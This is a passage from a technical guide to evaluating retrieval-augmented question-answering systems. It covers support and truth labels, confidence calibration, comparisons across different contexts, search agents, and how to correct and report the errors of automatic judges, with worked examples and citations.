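The 60 unsupported claims are a reason to consider changing the model or its instructions. But deleting all 60 would raise the share of true claims only from 87% to 90%, and readers would lose the 36 that are true.

Most of the false claims, 54 of 78, are supported by the retrieved passages. Telling the model to keep to its sources would not fix any of them. The evaluator should read the passages behind these claims to find out whether the passages are out of date, wrong or about something else. If better passages made all 54 claims true, the share of true claims would rise to 96%.

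To decide what to do about the confidence gap, the evaluator needs the individual confidence values. Suppose the system stated 0.98 for 500 claims, of which 450 are true, and 0.80 for the other 100, of which 72 are true. It is overconfident by 0.08 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.08. Subtracting 0.08 from every value would reduce the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would still be only 0.61. Of the 78 false claims, 50 are in the high-confidence group, where a reader is least likely to check.

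If the truth labeller had checked the claims against the context, all 540 supported claims would have counted as true. The measured truth rate would have been 90% and the confidence gap 0.05, and the 54 supported errors would not have appeared in the results.

### The same questions with different contexts

The labels don't always show what caused a wrong answer. If the context contained three of the four nuggets, the model may have needed the missing one or misread the others. Rerunning the same questions with different contexts helps separate these causes. The figures below are invented, and an answer counts as correct if it gets the main point of the question right.

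| Context | Result for 100 questions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 correct | Parametric knowledge |
| Retrieved | 70 correct | The system that people use |
| Ideal | 88 correct | Reading, when all the evidence is there |
| Altered | 75 follow the altered fact | Whether answers depend on the context |

With ideal context, this model would answer 18 more questions correctly. It answered the other 12 incorrectly even with all the evidence, so the evaluator should look for errors in reading and reasoning, or in the answer key.

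An ideal context contains the evidence that retrieval missed and leaves out the unhelpful passages it returned. An evaluator can separate the effects of these two differences by adding the missing passages to the retrieved ones and running the questions again.

Fixing the context also allows fair comparisons between models. One 2025 TREC task gave every participant the same ranked list of passages, so differences between their answers came from how they used the passages. Without a fixed context, a test may mainly compare what the models remember. On *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite when answering from memory, but above both when each model had the source page.

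Some tools sort wrong answers by whether the model had the evidence it needed. *RAGExplorer* (2026) classifies an error as the model's failure to extract the answer only if the context contained all of the required evidence. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) classifies search agents' failures as reasoning or format errors when the evidence was sufficient, and as search or retrieval errors when it wasn't. In *Doctor-RAG*, a model judges whether the evidence was sufficient, so errors in that judgment can lead to misclassified failures.

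### How parametric knowledge hides a retrieval failure

The overall score of 70 correct answers mixes questions that needed retrieval with questions that didn't. Suppose 41 of the 45 questions the model could answer from memory stay correct with the retrieved context. The other 29 correct answers then come from the 55 questions it could not answer from memory, so the system gets only 53% of the questions that retrieval was added to answer.

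The library assistant's failed search for late fees also wouldn't show up in an accuracy score, because its answer happened to be right, but the nugget labels record the failure.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, divided 1,000 questions in this way for each of several small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, retrieved passages produced correct answers to 8.0% of the questions it had got wrong from memory. They also turned 51.2% of its correct answers into wrong ones. It knew 18.5% of the answers to begin with, so the net effect of retrieval was a loss of about three percentage points:

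0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0

Even with "oracle" passages, which were meant to be ideal, the model answered only 14.6% of the unknown questions. Pandey concludes that small models are mostly unable to use what they retrieve, but the problem may instead be the passages. Pandey counted a passage as ideal if it contained the text of the correct answer and, searching about 2% of English Wikipedia, found one for 756 of the 1,000 questions. A passage can contain that text by coincidence without supporting the answer. The model refused to answer in 24% of its failures, which is the right response when the passage lacks the evidence. People need to check that an "ideal" passage is sufficient to answer the question before drawing conclusions about how well a model uses it.

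The system's instructions also affect how often a model's parametric knowledge hides a failed search. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known people and places. The model was right 83.7% of the time with no context and 77.6% with retrieved passages, but there were only 37 distinct questions, so the six-point difference could easily be chance. When given irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it refused every time. With this model and instruction, a failed search would therefore show up as a refusal instead of a correct answer from training.

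### Checking that an alteration worked

Altering a fact in the context tests whether answers follow the context, but errors in the test are easy to miss. In an earlier version of Fasolino's study, a programming error left one altered passage in every "clean" baseline. The corrected version recorded every edit. When the software tried to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6% of cases, because most passages contained no number it could change.

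Grouping the results by the edits actually made gave a much clearer picture. Among questions the model had answered correctly with clean passages, the share it no longer answered correctly was:

| Passages altered | No longer correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 35.7% |
| 2 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% |

An answer that is "no longer correct" may be a refusal rather than a repetition of the false fact. When all three passages contained an error, 15.2% of answers repeated one and 62.9% declined to commit. Some did both, stating the altered fact and then calling the context insufficient. An evaluator should therefore count repeated errors and refusals separately.

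*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tests whether context overrides what a model knows, using only questions that the model first answered correctly from memory, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a gap in the model's knowledge. However, the results apply only to facts the model knows, and a town's RAG system exists mainly to supply facts the model doesn't know.

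### Search agents

A search agent may choose different queries for the same question, so its context can vary from run to run. The evaluator has to save everything the agent reads in each run, score coverage for that run and average the scores over several runs. Some agents shorten or discard earlier results to save space. Scoring coverage for both the pages the agent found and the text it still had when it wrote the answer will show whether the agent lost evidence before answering.

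Altering the context is also harder because a change to an early search result can change the agent's later questions (*When Failures Propagate*, 2026). The evaluator must therefore let the agent continue from the altered result instead of reusing the rest of the old run. *When Failures Propagate* also warns that reading through a failed run can identify a suspicious step but can't establish that the step caused the wrong answer.

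*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) avoids the variation by fixing the evidence in advance. Three models received the same passages in three steps, and gave an answer and a confidence value before the first step and after each one. On HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 51.6% with no evidence, then 78.2%, 77.1% and 89.3% after the three successive steps. This method allows fair comparisons at each step, but it can't measure how well an agent searches, because the agent never chooses a query.

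Chhikara also fitted a correction to the models' confidence using answers they gave without evidence. The correction improved calibration after one or two steps of retrieval but worsened it for all three models after three steps. A developer should therefore fit any correction on answers produced with about as much searching as the agent does in use.

The corrected confidence also shows why every accuracy figure should be reported with the answer rate. When Mistral Small 4 answered MuSiQue questions only at a confidence of 0.7 or more, the correction raised the accuracy of its answers from 15.9% to 45.5%. But its answer rate fell from 99.7% to 7.3%, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 15.9% to 3.3%.

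### Models without retrieval

For a model that answers from memory, the evaluator should record retrieval coverage and support as "not applicable", because zeros would make the model look like a RAG system that failed. The evaluator can still use a nugget list to count how many of the needed facts the answer states.

### How far can automatic judges be trusted?

Automatic judges' mistakes vary by dataset, as Ding and colleagues showed in their audit of support scorers. Two earlier studies reached similar conclusions.

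*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets, including output from 37 language models. One metric, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 for agreement with human labels on one set of conversations but 0.49 on another, where guessing would score at least 0.50. GPT-4 had the highest average, 0.74, and the paper recommends it as the most reliable option. But GPT-4 and the classifier were scored on one scale and the other metrics on a different one, so the averages can't be used to rank all the metrics.

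In one study, two metrics labelled every response in two datasets a hallucination. Most of the responses were hallucinations, so the metrics appeared to agree, with more than 80% of their correct predictions overlapping. An evaluator can detect this problem by checking how often a judge accepts good claims and how often it rejects bad ones, instead of looking at a single accuracy figure.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, did this for five support judges on 11 datasets. They report two rates for each judge:

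- **Sensitivity** is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts.
- **Specificity** is the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B, a smaller model built for checking claims, had nearly the same average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%), but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the 11 datasets into 14. On five of these, the two judges agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had called unsupported. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 53%, while Bespoke-7B had almost the reverse.

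The study also found that all five judges tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of its wording. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. They are therefore likely to miss an error such as "5 pm" changed to "6 pm" in an otherwise copied sentence.

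The other bias affects judges that read a long document in pieces. When Godbole and Jia made Bespoke-7B do this, it rejected more claims that drew on widely separated parts of the document.

### Showing the judge human-labelled examples

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge more help. Before the judge assesses a summary of an article, FaithJudge gives it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations.

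FaithBench has ten summaries of each of 75 articles. For each summary, FaithJudge gives the judge model the labels for the other nine. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, while no earlier method tested exceeded 68.8%. FaithBench leaves unusual room for improvement because it consists of articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed. On RAGTruth's question-answering data, FaithJudge raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%.

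FaithJudge often accepts summaries that add true information not found in the article, which is a weakness when measuring support separately from truth. FaithBench labels these summaries "benign", and FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 as consistent with their articles. The 84.0% figure excludes them. Counting them as unsupported, as a strict definition of support requires, lowers the judge's specificity from 81% to 74%.

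FaithJudge also requires human labels for other answers based on the same source as the answer being judged. This suits a leaderboard, which tests every new model on the same articles. FaithJudge is less useful to a town whose residents ask new questions every day, unless the answers keep drawing on the same few pages.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true support rate from the rate the judge reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for diagnostic tests.

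The judge accepts some claims correctly and others by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the 540 claims accepted in the sample of 600 were the work of an automatic judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Then:

0.90 = true rate × 0.95 + (1 − true rate) × 0.20

0.90 = 0.20 + 0.75 × true rate

true rate = 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.933

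So about 93% of the claims, or 560 of the 600, have support. Counting the claims confirms this, since the judge accepts 95% of the 560 supported claims (532) and 20% of the 40 unsupported ones (8), for a total of 540.

The general formula is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula corrects the total but not the individual labels. Of the 60 claims that this judge rejects, 28 have support, but the formula can't identify which ones. It also can't correct the table that combines support with truth, because that requires knowing which claims the judge got wrong.

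### When the correction fails

The result depends heavily on the two error rates. If the judge's sensitivity on these claims were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same observed rate of 90% would imply that every claim has support. With a sensitivity of 0.98, the estimated true rate would be just under 90%. The formula can also give impossible results. With the original error rates, an observed rate of 97% implies a true rate of about 103%.

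Weak judges make this worse. The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 0 for a judge that guesses. As the divisor approaches 0, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new claims as on the claims people labelled. Lee and colleagues show that the true support rate can differ between the two sets without causing bias. A change in the kind of text can cause bias, because a judge that tends to reject supported claims when they are paraphrased will have lower sensitivity on a model that paraphrases more.

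Godbole and Jia tested this on four parts of RAGTruth. They measured Bespoke-7B's error rates on one system's answers and used those rates to correct its results for five other systems. The figures are average errors in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

| Type of source text | No correction | Corrected | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
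| Search passages | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction helped on only one of the four, partly because good systems produce few unsupported claims, which leaves little data for estimating specificity. Godbole and Jia advise against using the system with the fewest errors to estimate it. Adjusting the judge's cut-off score for accepting a claim until the judge's total matched the human total worked better on all four, but this can't be done with a judge that outputs only yes or no.

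Comparing two models with one shared correction for judge errors is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one case in the study, a shared correction made the more accurate model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting both results.

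### Is it better to label the claims directly?

Suppose people label 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims to measure the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the estimate of 93% a margin of about six points either way. If the same people instead labelled 200 claims drawn at random from the sample, they could estimate the support rate directly with a margin of about 3.5 points, so the judge adds nothing in this example.

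Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. They compared human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers with the choices of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6. For every judge, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise result than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that correcting it gave the more precise result.

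A middle course is to use the random sample of human labels to adjust the judge's acceptance rate. If people accept 186 of the 200 claims and the judge accepts 180 of the same 200, the judge's rate is three percentage points too low. The evaluator adds three points to the judge's 90% rate for all 600 claims, which gives 93%. A refined version of this method performed better than the shared correction in Fiedler's simulations. However, the method requires the labelled claims to be a random sample of the claims under test.

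### Claims from the same answer are not independent

Even perfect labels leave sampling error, because a different 100 questions would give different results. The usual standard error for a share s of n independent claims is:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

For 90% support among 600 claims, the standard error is 1.2 points and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 2.4 points. But the six claims in an answer share a context, so several may fail together if the search returns the wrong page. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how often claims in the same group share a result. If all six claims in every answer got the same label, the sample would contain only 100 independent observations and the margin would be 5.9 points. The real margin will usually be between 2.4 and 5.9 points.

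On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. The free software *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors for language-model tests.

When two systems answer the same questions, Miller advises calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then averaging the differences. This removes much of the variation caused by questions that are hard for both systems. Running each question several times also helps, up to a point, but repeated answers to one question belong in the same cluster.

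These formulas work poorly on small groups. If all 20 claims in a group are true, the standard error is zero, as if 20 claims were enough for complete certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for fewer than a few hundred data points. That warning applies to the 60 unsupported claims in the sample of 600. Their truth rate of 60% has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so a change to 50% in the next test might be due to chance.

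### Keeping the cost down

Checking truth usually takes the longest, because the labeller has to find and assess sources. If a support label takes one minute and a truth label takes five, labelling the 600 claims takes 10 hours for support and 50 for truth. Checking two random claims from each answer would cut the truth labelling to about 17 hours. Precision would fall less than the drop in the number of claims suggests, because the information from claims in the same answer partly overlaps. For the same reason, two claims from each of 100 answers usually give a more precise estimate than six claims from each of 33.

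Checking only the claims that an automatic judge has flagged saves work, but any false claims the judge accepted are still counted as true.

The extra contexts add more computing time than labour. Someone has to write the ideal and altered contexts, but the answers need only a right-or-wrong grade. An evaluator could collect the basic labels regularly and run these comparisons when a system changes or its scores fall.

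### What to report

The table gives the results for the invented sample, based on human labels. The margins treat each question as one observation, which is the most cautious assumption.

| Measure | Result | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 100% (100 of 100 questions) | What counts as a refusal |
| Retrieval coverage | 80% ± 8 (320 of 400 nuggets) | Who wrote the nuggets, and from what |
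| Support | 90% ± 6 (540 of 600 claims) | Whole context or cited passages, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity if automatic |
| Truth | 87% ± 7 (522 of 600 claims) | The reference, its date and the share of unverifiable claims |
| Truth of supported claims | 90% (486 of 540) | How many errors came from outdated or mistaken passages |
| Truth of unsupported claims | 60% (36 of 60) | The small number of claims |
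| Calibration | Mean confidence 0.95, gap 0.08, ECE 0.08 | The question put to the model, and the bins |
| Discrimination | AUROC 0.61 | Whether it covers refused questions |
| Correct with no, retrieved and ideal context | 45, 70 and 88 of 100 | How people checked the ideal context |
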